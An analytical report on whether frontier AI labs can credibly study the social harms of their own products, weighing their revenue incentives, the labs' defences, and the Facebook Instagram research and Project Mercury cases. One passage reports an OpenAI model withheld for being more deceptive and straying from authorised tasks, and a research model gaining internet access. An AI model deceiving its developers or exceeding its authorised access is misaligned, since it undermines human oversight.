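# Studying AI's social harms inside the companies that build AI

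## Why the two kinds of work conflict

Some companies that build AI also pay researchers to study the harm it may do to jobs, mental health, relationships and public life. A researcher at one of these companies can end up measuring a harm that grows with her employer's sales. Suppose she studies whether people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day see less of their friends. The company earns more when more people use the chatbot and use it more often, but if she finds a harm, the obvious remedy is less use. The company also pays her salary, holds the conversation records she needs and decides whether she may publish.

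A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, or Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Social risk means harm that AI use may do to people or institutions at scale, such as job loss, emotional dependence, manipulation or concentrated power. It may be a social risk if tens of millions of people each week talk to a chatbot about a bad evening instead of calling a friend, though it isn't if one person does. Social-risk research is a lab's study of such harms, for instance through a survey of how often heavy users saw friends last month. Capabilities work is the research, engineering and product work that makes models more capable or more widely used. One example is giving a chatbot memory so that users can continue last week's conversation about a quarrel, which may well change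 the survey's results.

Each lab draws its own line between social risk and safety. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) sorts possible harms into physical, psychological, economic and societal ones, plus harms to individual autonomy. Most of what this report counts as social risk falls under the last four. Much of what labs call safety research falls outside social risk, such as tests of whether a model obeys its developers or would help someone make a weapon. The academic literature has a similar split. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) collected 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety. The ethics papers dealt largely with injustice and tangible harms, and the safety papers with risks that more capable models might bring. The study used a language model to grade how far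 each paper dealt with the other field's concerns, and 95.4% were rated disengaged. A lab can therefore publish a great deal of genuine safety research and very little on how its product affects its users.

### How the labs earn money

Frontier labs sell monthly subscriptions to individuals and workplace accounts to firms. They also charge software developers based on how much they use the labs' models through an API, which lets one program call on another. Some sell advertising. Investors pay for much of the new computing power because they expect these sources of revenue to grow.

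In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), described the result as a flywheel in which computing power makes better models possible, better models attract more users, users bring revenue, and revenue pays for more computing power. By her figures, OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, while its computing power rose from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts. Social-risk research is not part of this cycle, though it may protect it by heading off a scandal or a lawsuit.

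A rough sketch shows where income and harm meet:

income = users × use per user × income per unit of use

harm = users × use per user × harm per unit of use

The first two terms are the same in both lines. If one weekly user in a thousand were harmed (an invented rate), a service with a billion weekly users would harm a million people. Doubling the users would double the harm and roughly double the income. A researcher can lower the harm per hour of use without coming into conflict with the sales department. They conflict when the only remedy that works is fewer hours or fewer users.

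The sketch closely fits usage-based access but not flat subscriptions, where an extra hour of use brings in no money and uses computing power. With a flat subscription, the company gains from regular users when they renew. Friar wrote that as AI moves from novelty to habit, use becomes "deeper and more persistent", and that this predictability strengthens the economics of the platform. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) reports that people send roughly 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, and presents this as a sign of growing confidence in the technology. It may be, but a researcher studying dependence would want to know who sends the extra messages and what they are about.

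Critics worry most about advertising income because of its history. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted the common complaint that ads reward technology companies for keeping people on their services as long as possible, and reported that OpenAI was projecting $100 billion in advertising revenue by 2030. The business is still far from that size but is growing quickly. It reached an annualised rate of $1 billion in less than 200 days, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By early December the rate was $3 billion after a holiday shopping spike, as EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reported. Before launching ads, OpenAI set out principles stating that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and puts user trust ahead of revenue. That is a real commitment about what its engineers aim for, but the incentive remains,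 because the company can still earn more whenever people spend more time in ChatGPT.

Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads. Its programming tool, Claude Code, and its business customers together bring in more than half its revenue, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. This probably weakens the conflict over emotional dependence and strengthens the one over jobs, because many business customers are paying for work that their staff used to do.

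Speed matters as well as volume. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the company's prospectus, attributes a slowdown in Anthropic's growth in the third quarter of 2026 largely to a period when its models compared poorly with rivals'. If a few months of weaker models can slow growth that much, a few months spent waiting for a study could too. Studies of social harm are slow because depression or polarisation may build up over years of use. A trial lasting a few weeks can miss them, and by the time a longer one produces results, the company may have replaced the model its subjects were using. A quick release also means that a very large number of people encounter the new model before anyone has measured its effects on them.

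### Four points at which the conflict can act

An employer with a stake in the answer can influence research when staff choose questions, ask for data or try to publish, and when a finding calls for a change to the product. Most of the evidence of this comes from older industries and social media. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gathers much of it and stresses that the usual methods of influence involve no fraud.

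A company's influence on research is hardest to detect in the choice of questions. Tobacco companies promoted research on the link between asbestos and lung cancer, which is real and important but also drew attention away from cigarettes. Of the projects that the food industry sponsored, 40% looked at lack of physical activity as a cause of ill health and 10% at highly processed food, according to a study cited in *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. Facebook argued in a study that users were more responsible than its algorithm for polarisation. Any of this work may be sound. An AI lab could likewise study whether lonely people use chatbots more, or whether a warmer tone and a longer memory make people lonelier. The second question is about the product rather than its users, so it is the only one likely to lead to a request for engineers to change something.

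Access to data is the best argument for doing the research inside a lab. The company has the conversations, and its users' privacy is a good reason not to share them. Outsiders who rely on a company's goodwill can get their data late and incomplete. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recount that researchers who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Facebook's parent company Meta, waited almost two years for their data. The researchers had published several papers before anyone discovered that nearly half of the users with identified political preferences were missing. There is no sign that Meta did this on purpose, but nobody outside the company could compare the data with anything else. Outsiders have the same problem with a lab's own studies of its chat records.

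Another source of conflict is publication control, the employer's power to approve, delay, change or stop a study. Technology companies generally require their scientists to sign non-disclosure agreements and get approval before publishing. Meta has published findings that Facebook helps people through grief, helps them live longer and increases voter turnout, and each may well be true. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no published study in which Facebook reported that a remedy it had tried failed or made matters worse. Since most organisations try several things before one works, they suspect that the failures went unpublished.

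A finding can also reach the public and change nothing, or change the product only temporarily. During a study of the 2020 US election that Meta ran jointly with academics, the company introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content. These reduced that content while the researchers were measuring, and Meta did not disclose them when the results came out. When a lasting change follows, it matters whether it cost the company anything. Anthropic credits its work on harms with stricter enforcement when it first let Claude operate a computer, and with a 45% cut in unnecessary refusals by a later model. A model that refuses less is also easier to sell, so the stricter enforcement is better evidence that research influenced a decision.

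The strongest link between a finding and a product would be a release gate, a rule that a model may not be released until it passes a specified test. Anthropic wrote its framework for social harms to complement its policy on catastrophic risks. Which social risks have their own release gate, at Anthropic or any other lab, is a separate question.

The cases at Facebook, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can be judged on these four points. A company may do well on one and badly on another, for example by publishing an unwelcome study in full and then not changing the product.

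### Conflict of interest and proven bias

A person has a conflict of interest as soon as her findings can affect her income or her employer's, even if she never distorts a result. Showing that anyone biased or suppressed findings requires separate evidence of what they did.

Conflicts of interest are too common to be proof of bias. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found one in about a third of peer-reviewed papers on language technology, and does not treat that as a problem in itself. Kasirzadeh, whose survey of ethics and safety papers appears above, lists Google DeepMind as one of two affiliations. That is a conflict in a paper about how firms and others define responsible AI, but it is not evidence that the survey is slanted.

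Incentives still matter somewhat, because industry-sponsored research in many fields tends to reach conclusions that favour the sponsor. *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* describes this "funding effect" as independent of the quality of the methods. A company can produce it without any scientist being dishonest, by funding people whose views and methods already suit it and leaving them alone. The effect is a pattern across many studies, so it gives readers reason to discount a sponsored literature somewhat but doesn't show which of the studies are wrong.

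Evidence of actual bias is harder to get and tends to be open to dispute. In the 2020 election research, people who stayed off the platform cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump. If staying off had no effect, the chance of a difference that large was 1.5%, below the usual 5% limit. The researchers then corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested, which raised the figure to 7.6%, and they reported no significant effect. Meta's own researchers had used the 5% limit without this correction when they measured benefits to voter turnout, and had accepted 10% in a study of benefits to well-being. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see a double standard, and it looks like one. But correcting for many outcomes is ordinary good practice, and the contrast would have to recur across a good number of studies to show a policy.

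Failure to disclose is easier to establish. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that AI companies directly influence the evidence that regulators use. It points to a 2024 policy article in which five of the seventeen authors did not disclose their for-profit affiliations. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research. Whether or not the article's argument was sound, readers could not take these affiliations into account, as they may have wanted to.

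The useful evidence of suppression is an internal study that differs from the published one, a written order to change or drop a result, or consistent accounts from several people who were there. Most of it comes from leaks. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think the leaks so far point to a much larger volume of suppressed work. They may be right, but people leak what alarms them, so leaks are a poor guide to how often a company suppresses a study.

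### Hypocrisy and effect

Hypocrisy is a charge against people whose conduct contradicts the worries they profess, and the labs invite it. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's prospectus, a document meant to sell shares in a company that makes AI, warned that AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries". Some readers will call this hypocrisy and others candour, and a lawyer might add that companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

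Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and adds a duty to consider the people whom the company's conduct materially affects. This legal form does not settle the conflict, because a duty to balance these interests does not specify how much each should count when a study of users' well-being threatens a product launch.

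The sincerity of the people involved is weak evidence of whether the arrangement reduces harm. Sincere people can run a research team whose findings nobody acts on, and a company that wanted only good press might still release figures that help a government prepare for job losses.

The answer depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the lab had no such team, perhaps nobody would have looked. If the same researchers worked at a university, they could publish what they liked but might never see the conversations. Labs often prefer to compare themselves with a less careful rival. That comparison leads easily to the "race to the top", the claim that a careful lab that succeeds commercially will push its rivals to copy its safety practices.

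In-house research could also do harm. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe partnerships that a company enters with academics with its business goals in mind as "performative collaboration", and they compare the effect on its image to greenwashing. If a lab's own studies reassure customers and legislators in the same way, they could increase use and delay regulation, and the harm could grow even if every published figure were correct.

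## The arguments labs give, and the objections

Labs and their staff mostly defend the arrangement by arguing that without it, less careful companies would build the same models, rivals would have no good example to follow, outsiders would lack the means to study the harm, and nobody inside would argue for delay when a release was due. Most of these arguments began as answers to the fear that AI could kill everyone or escape human control, and not all of them work as well for job loss or emotional dependence.

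### Someone else will build it

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls the passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". If powerful AI will arrive whatever one company does, a careful company that stays out does not prevent it and loses any say in how it arrives. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) forecasts continued rapid progress with less certainty, but reaches much the same conclusion. It argues that safety research needs an organisation that can work with the largest models and puts safety first.

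The people most worried about the dangers rely most heavily on this defence. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2025) explained why he was leaving a grant-making foundation to help design Claude's character. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and does not think its benefits currently justify that risk. He writes that the only viable justifications for trying to build superintelligence "appeal to the possibility that someone else will develop it anyways".

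A sum with invented numbers shows what has to be true for the defence to work. Set the harm that AI would do without the lab at 1. By joining, the lab speeds up the field and raises the harm by a share s. With probability p it ends up leading the field, and if it leads, its care cuts the harm by a share r. Then:

expected harm = (1 + s) × (1 − p × r)

Joining helps only if the result is below 1. Suppose the lab has a 30% chance of leading and would halve the harm if it did. The second bracket is then 0.85, so s must stay below 1/0.85 − 1, or about 18%. If the lab's entry raises harm by 10%, expected harm falls to 0.935, and if it raises harm by 25%, expected harm rises to about 1.06. If the lab has only a 10% chance of leading, s must stay below about 5%. Even with a 30% chance, the lab fails to lead 70% of the time, and its entry then only adds harm.

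The quantities s, p and r are related, but the sum treats them as separate. A lab improves its chance of leading by training larger models sooner, which also spurs on its rivals, so p and s tend to rise together. The same pressure can lower r. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. The sum also leaves out the effects a lab can have without leading. A lab in third place might invent a safety technique that everyone adopts, or damage relations among the labs so badly that they can't agree to slow down.

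For social risk, the biggest simplification is using one number for every kind of harm. A careful leader could control its models well and still sell software that replaces as many office workers as a careless leader's would, so r may be close to zero for job loss. If r is zero, any speeding-up makes matters worse, however likely the lab is to lead. Emotional dependence may be different, since a leading lab could design a chatbot that encourages people to log off, although its users might not stay with it.

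Nobody has measured s, because that would require a history in which the lab never existed. Chips, investment and rival labs all changed during the same years, and companies don't reveal why they trained a model when they did. Informed people therefore rely on judgement, and they disagree. Carlsmith feels worse about an AI industry without Anthropic than one with it, though he is less sure than he would like to be. Zarkesh (2026), who spent nearly two years at Anthropic and was leading a research infrastructure team by the end, reaches the opposite conclusion in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. Zarkesh says Anthropic sped up the race in three ways: it pushed the frontier forward itself, Chinese developers trained their models on its models' outputs (a practice called distillation), and it put pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems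 to build more capable AI systems. The letter gives no figure for any of these effects.

The size of s may also have changed. Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but chose not to release it to the public. It wrote that it began releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. According to Zarkesh, the company at first doubted whether it should do capabilities work at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without advancing it, and later came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Someone whose calculation favoured joining in 2022 would need to redo it for each of those strategies.

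Zarkesh also objects that Anthropic, which does the calculating, has a stake in the result. The defence holds only if Anthropic's rivals are worse than it is, so the company has a reason to go on thinking badly of them. If OpenAI were nearly as careful, r would shrink and the case for Anthropic's speed would weaken. Zarkesh noticed feeling the same pull, but did not appreciate its full extent until after leaving.

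Defenders of the company reply that some rivals don't believe in the risks and would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew, because they could then hire more easily and would have a better chance of winning. That may well be true, and it is a reason not to quit now, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was right to join the race or that it must keep its present pace.

### The race to the top

Amodei gave a full defence of the race to the top in October 2026, when he answered a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the exchange. Amodei argues that Anthropic can "raise the bar for the entire industry" by showing how to build AI responsibly, and that this works far better if Anthropic is at the frontier.

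The mechanism works only if someone makes rivals worse off for being careless. Customers might ask for the careful lab's safeguards, or legislators might write its practices into law. Staff can also put pressure on rivals. Fortune (2024) reported that AI companies' reputations for safety were affecting where researchers and engineers chose to work, and that Anthropic had gained most from this. The careful lab's commercial success matters because if it went bankrupt, its rivals would conclude that being careful is unprofitable.

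The best-known test case is Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks, published in September 2023. The policy listed dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model would need once it reached them. OpenAI published a similar draft framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The order fits the claim that rivals copied Anthropic, but outsiders were also pushing all three companies to adopt such policies. The evaluation group now called METR had developed much of the idea and was urging developers to adopt it. The British government asked the leading labs for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Google DeepMind's framework came out days before a second summit, in Seoul, where sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind.

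The three policies use different categories and thresholds, so the other labs didn't simply copy Anthropic's text. Testimony from the people who drafted the later policies would be better evidence of Anthropic's influence than the dates. Without it, the most reasonable guess is that Anthropic's example led the other labs to adopt their policies somewhat sooner and made the policies somewhat more alike. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a pseudonymous essay that calls the strategy deeply flawed, concedes that Anthropic "has probably counterfactually improved some of the safety practices of its competitors". This is stronger evidence than an employee's praise because it comes from a critic, but the essay says only "probably".

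A newer candidate is the embedded evaluator, an outside inspector who works within a lab. Zarkesh counts Anthropic's decision to bring in such evaluators among the company's meaningful sacrifices. By 19 November, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, was referring to OpenAI's new "somewhat embedded evaluators". OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, or both companies may have responded to the same run of alarming incidents.

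The supposedly less careful lab can also set an example. In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' pretraining losses, which measure how well a model predicts text before any later training. Zarkesh calls this an olive branch, because labs guard these figures closely and OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. Rivals can just as easily copy a lab that weakens its commitments, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

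Some critics say Anthropic's founders set the wrong example well before they founded the company, by acting as moderate accelerationists, people who sped up AI development while giving safety as their reason. While at OpenAI, Amodei and several future Anthropic colleagues worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. They also published the "scaling laws", which showed that language models improve predictably with more data, more computing power and greater size. Anthropic credits members of its founding team with developing those laws and leading the training of GPT-3. Anyone who read the results could see where to spend money, and the critics think rivals copied this scaling much more eagerly than they later copied any safety policy.

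The usual answer is that someone else would soon have scaled up language models anyway. Critics point out that Google invented the transformer, the design underlying these models, but didn't fully commit to them until ChatGPT became a sensation. That suggests the boom could have come later. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, well over a year after Anthropic's founders left, and Anthropic was holding back its own model at the time. The founders bear some responsibility for the speed of the race, but it is hard to say how much.

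Nate Soares, who has warned about advanced AI for many years, raises a different kind of objection in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, written under his forum name, So8res (2026). He is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if one can do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who takes on the task also takes on a greater duty, "to do everything in your power to *change the circumstances*". On this view, a lab that calls the race dangerous and says it is trapped in it should use its influence to end the race, as well as setting a good example within it.

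Anthropic can reply that it has been trying. Olson (2026), in the critical column *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, noted that Amodei had published an essay proposing that labs slow down their most advanced research. In his answer to Calvin, Amodei listed other steps he said had lost the company money or goodwill, including its support for SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and its strong safeguards against biological weapons. Zarkesh adds that Anthropic has delayed its next frontier training run and moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety.

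Anthropic gave some congressional offices a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the head of the company's federal affairs team as saying that Amodei's ideas about slowing down were too new to include. Mowshowitz objected that a bill a company circulates shows what it is asking for, and that Anthropic asked for too little. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's hawkish views of its competitors and of China have held back cooperation at home and abroad.

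Calvin's list had nine items, including computing deals worth $500 billion and a comment by Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the comment and the draft bill better, and defended the spending as ordinary business. That defence fits his theory, because a lab that must be at the frontier to have influence must buy computing power. By the same reasoning, almost any expansion can count as part of the safety strategy. No company could meet Soares's standard of doing literally everything in its power. A fairer standard would be whether the lab backs binding limits that would make it lose its own lead, and Anthropic's record on that is mixed.

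Rivals have less to copy on social risk. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, argues that Anthropic's safety policy has from the beginning focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from existing chatbots. If rivals copied the policy, they copied that gap too. They also have most reason to copy whatever seems to have made the careful lab successful, and a rule that reduces hours of use is unlikely to look like a reason for its success. Anthropic's promise to keep Claude free of ads was perhaps a real test of whether rivals would follow, and OpenAI went on building its advertising business.

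### Only insiders have the models and the data

In its *Core views*, Anthropic gives its research reasons for being at the frontier. Large models behave differently from small ones, sometimes in sudden and unpredictable ways, so a researcher who works only on small models may never encounter the problems that matter. Some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how a method changes as models grow, and if future models prove very dangerous, the evidence will probably have to come from such models. In a footnote, Anthropic adds that API access is not enough, because to examine a model's inner workings or change its training, researchers need models they developed themselves.

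The document admits there is a tradeoff. It argues that safety research must not speed up the release of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying models far behind the frontier. *The Checklist*, a plan for safety work from inside Anthropic, says more bluntly that if the company can't get enough computing power or botches a major training run, it loses most of its chance to contribute. The plan therefore calls staying close to the frontier "perhaps our top priority" in the current phase, subject to safety constraints that may be very demanding.

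This argument is fairly strong for research on how models work inside, but social-risk research mostly needs something else. Somebody studying whether a chatbot makes people lonely seldom needs to retrain it. She needs to know how people use it and what happens in the rest of their lives, and the company's records cover only the first. A chat log can show that a man talked to Claude for three hours on Saturday, but not that he skipped a dinner, unless he mentions it. It also omits what he did on a rival's chatbot and everything after he cancels his account. A university could recruit heavy users of several chatbots, ask them to share their chat histories, and follow them for two years.

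Labs have an advantage in comparing versions of a product. A lab can give half the users in an experiment a chatbot with a colder tone or a shorter memory, and can do this on a large scale in a week. A university study can't easily do the same, and its volunteers may differ from other users.

Only a company's own staff can study its users' conversations partly because of the company's own choices. Privacy is a reason not to hand the records out, but outside researchers could work on them under supervision inside the company's systems. A company that declines such an arrangement can't argue very convincingly that only its own staff are in a position to do the work.

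In its 2023 document, Anthropic considers an optimistic future in which catastrophe is very unlikely and the main risks include widespread automation and shifts in international power. It argues that reducing those harms will take a good deal of research by labs and also by "third parties such as academia and civil society institutions". Its claim that safety researchers must have their own frontier models concerns the more frightening scenarios. Applying that claim to studies of jobs or loneliness goes beyond what Anthropic argued.

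The argument from usage data is also circular, unlike the argument from model access. A company can observe how a chatbot affects fifty million people only after it gets fifty million people to use it. If the company uses that data to justify selling the chatbot, its research depends on the exposure it is supposed to assess, and a bigger market share would always improve the study. A drug company, by contrast, has to test a new medicine on a limited number of patients before selling it to the public.

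### Insiders can change decisions

Research does little good unless someone acts on it. Anthropic argues that a safety-minded organisation also needs to know how to apply new safety research to real systems quickly, which is easier for people who work on those systems. In a memo to staff, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, made a similar point about building solutions as well as publishing research. Carlsmith adds that labs are unusually well placed to share credible evidence of danger and to support regulation. He therefore doubts that people who want to restrain AI development should always work from outside.

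The best recent evidence for this view comes from OpenAI, where a release gate seems to have worked. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was reportedly more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

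OpenAI also paused work twice. In August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had since cut live internet access from frontier training and that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

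These costs were real but fairly short-lived. Mowshowitz listed GPT-6.2 Astra among OpenAI's new models by 19 November, so the company had a successor on sale within about two months. The headline of Jasper Jackson's article in the newsletter Transformer called the shelving a good decision but said OpenAI shouldn't be the one to make it. That objection applies to every decision of this kind, because a company that can stop a release on its own authority can also decide to go ahead with it.

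The shelving and the pauses concerned how models behave and whether OpenAI could contain them. None followed from a finding about jobs, loneliness or public life. Staff can test a model for deception before release, in time to act on the result. Customers also have little use for an agent that lies or strays from its task, so catching these problems is partly good for sales. Emotional dependence appears over months after release, in people who may be very satisfied customers. The Astra decision is good evidence that OpenAI's safety staff can stop a model that misbehaves, but it provides very little evidence about whether a social-risk researcher could stop a model because users were becoming dependent on it.

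Departures are the main evidence against the insiders' case. Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that OpenAI had put new products ahead of safety and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He then joined Anthropic, and Fortune noted that he wasn't the first leader to do so. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October 2026. According to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026), he called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. His exit became public within weeks of the Astra decision, so a company can stop an unsafe model and still lose the person responsible for explaining its safety to the public.

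Resignations and announced decisions are both biased evidence of how arguments inside companies end. People who lose an argument sometimes resign and publish a letter, while those who win usually keep working. Companies announce the launches they cancel for safety reasons but seldom disclose the warnings they overrule.

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, published an open letter on 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), asking safety-minded staff to leave instead of trying to win these arguments from inside. He wrote that the companies' safety efforts are not slowing the race enough and "sometimes conflict with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship". He rejected the argument that the United States must get there before China, and each company's belief that it alone would use the technology morally, because in his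 view none of them is ready to build AI safely. He also wrote that for years he avoided facing the possibility that his life's work could do harm. Zarkesh describes something similar from inside Anthropic.

Bengio granted that people have real reasons to stay, above all access to far more information and resources than the public has. He openly declared his own interest as the founder of LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safe AI and wants to recruit the people he is addressing. He wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to the work.

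His appeal is strongest as a call for collective action. A lab can replace one careful researcher with somebody less careful, so a single departure may mainly remove a voice from the meetings. The lab can't easily replace a few hundred researchers who leave together, and it also loses some of the respectability that helps it recruit and persuade governments. But each person has to decide without knowing how many others will leave.

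Several people who stay have said publicly that they share the critics' fears. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning about the race, key staff who remained endorsed his view (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Staff at Anthropic can evidently say such things and keep their jobs, which has some value. It is harder to tell from outside whether saying them changes what the company does.

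In one of the most detailed replies, Carlsmith argues that it could be right for him to work at Anthropic even if the company as a whole did more harm than good, provided that his own work helped. He admits that like-minded colleagues and company shares could distort his judgement, and that his presence might persuade people to trust Anthropic more than they should. He also worries that the company is hiring too many of the people who care about safety, and accepts that he is adding to the problem. He resolved to manage his finances so that he could leave comfortably, and to treat any serious limit on his public writing as a strong reason to go.

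Before joining Anthropic, he agreed terms that let him write freely about AI as long as he speaks only for himself. He needs the company's approval only for writing specifically about his work there. Those terms are generous for a philosopher with views on AI in general, but a social-risk researcher under them would need approval to write about the findings she was hired to produce.

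## Two earlier cases: Facebook's research on teenagers and Google's paper on language models

Before any company had a widely used chatbot, Facebook and Google employed people to study the harm their technology might do. Facebook kept private its staff's findings about teenagers on Instagram until an employee leaked them. Zoë Hitzig raised this precedent when she resigned from OpenAI in February 2026. Google ordered its researchers to withdraw a paper that criticized large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots.

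### What Facebook's researchers found about Instagram

Between 2019 and 2021 Facebook (renamed Meta in October 2021) ran focus groups, online surveys and diary studies on how Instagram affected its young users. In 2021 its staff also surveyed tens of thousands of people and matched their answers to company records of how long they had spent on Instagram and what they had seen there, which nobody outside the company could have done.

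*Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) reported the results in the Wall Street Journal. Of the teenage girls, 32% said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. In a study of American and British teenagers, more than 40% of users who felt unattractive said the feeling had begun on the app. Among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced those thoughts to Instagram. The researchers thought that Instagram encouraged harmful comparison more than TikTok or Snapchat did, because Instagram focuses heavily on bodies and lifestyle. Many teenagers said they wanted to use it less but couldn't stop. The researchers also found that most teenagers could manage these effects, and that the pleasure of using the app could outweigh them.

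The documents came from Frances Haugen, a product manager who copied thousands of pages before leaving Facebook in 2021. According to a case study from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, she gave them to Congress and news organisations. She publicly identified herself that October.

Until then, Facebook's executives had described the research evidence as mild or reassuring. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told Congress in March 2021 that using social apps to connect with people can benefit mental health. In May, Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, called its effect on teenagers' well-being probably "quite small". When two senators asked for the internal studies in August, Facebook sent six pages without them. It said it kept such research confidential "to promote frank and open dialogue and brainstorming internally". This concern has some merit, because staff may write less frankly if they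 expect newspapers to publish their slides. But it doesn't justify giving the public a rosier account than executives were receiving.

After the leak, Facebook said it was "simply not accurate" that the research showed Instagram to be toxic for teenage girls. It released two of the slide decks with its own annotations, according to Techyes' *This is Facebook's internal research on the mental health effects of Instagram*. Facebook also pointed out that the survey had asked about twelve problems, including loneliness, anxiety and sadness. For every problem except body image, more of the girls who had it said Instagram made it better than said Instagram made it worse.

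In one of the most quoted lines, Facebook's staff wrote on a 2019 slide, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook fairly pointed out that the figure covered only girls who had such issues. If half of all girls had them (a made-up share, for illustration), the figure would be about one girl in six. About 22 million American teenagers were using Instagram every day, and if half of them were girls, one in six would still be about 1.8 million.

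A harder problem is that the studies mostly asked teenagers what had caused their own unhappiness, which people are not very good at judging. Two Facebook researchers told the Journal that some samples were small and that some findings left cause and effect unclear. The studies gave Facebook strong reason to investigate further but could not show how much harm Instagram did.

Facebook responded weakly to its own findings. Teenagers had said that the count of "likes" under each photo made them anxious, so Instagram tested hiding the count in a pilot called Project Daisy. The test showed no improvement in overall well-being. Facebook offered the change to users anyway in May 2021, after executives argued to Zuckerberg that the press and parents would see it as a sign that Instagram cared, though Mosseri admitted publicly that the change made little difference to how people felt.

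Researchers also proposed showing users less celebrity content about fashion and beauty and more from close friends, which would have changed the product much more. A colleague objected that celebrities with perfect lives were key to the app. One former researcher explained why it was hard to get a hearing: "We're standing directly between people and their bonuses". Two years of internal presentations had not led Facebook to pause its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13, but the leak did, within two weeks of the Journal's article.

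### Project Mercury

A better way to find out whether an app makes people unhappy is to have some of them stop using it. If researchers choose at random who stops and who carries on, the two groups should otherwise be alike, and a later difference in mood probably comes from stopping. In 2019 Meta began a project of this kind, code-named Project Mercury, and worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure what happened when people deactivated their accounts.

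People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted in a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2025). Meta called off further work and didn't publish the result. The result became public in November 2025 through *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief by lawyers for American school districts that are suing Meta and other platforms. The lawyers obtained the documents through discovery, in which each side of a lawsuit must hand over relevant records. They chose their quotations to win a case, so the brief is good evidence that the study took place but much weaker evidence of why it ended.

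Meta and the plaintiffs disagree about why the company stopped the study. The plaintiffs' lawyers say that Meta internally dismissed the findings as tainted by the "media narrative" about the company, and HackerNoon reports that a staff member privately insisted the evidence was valid. A Meta spokesman said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, according to The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025).

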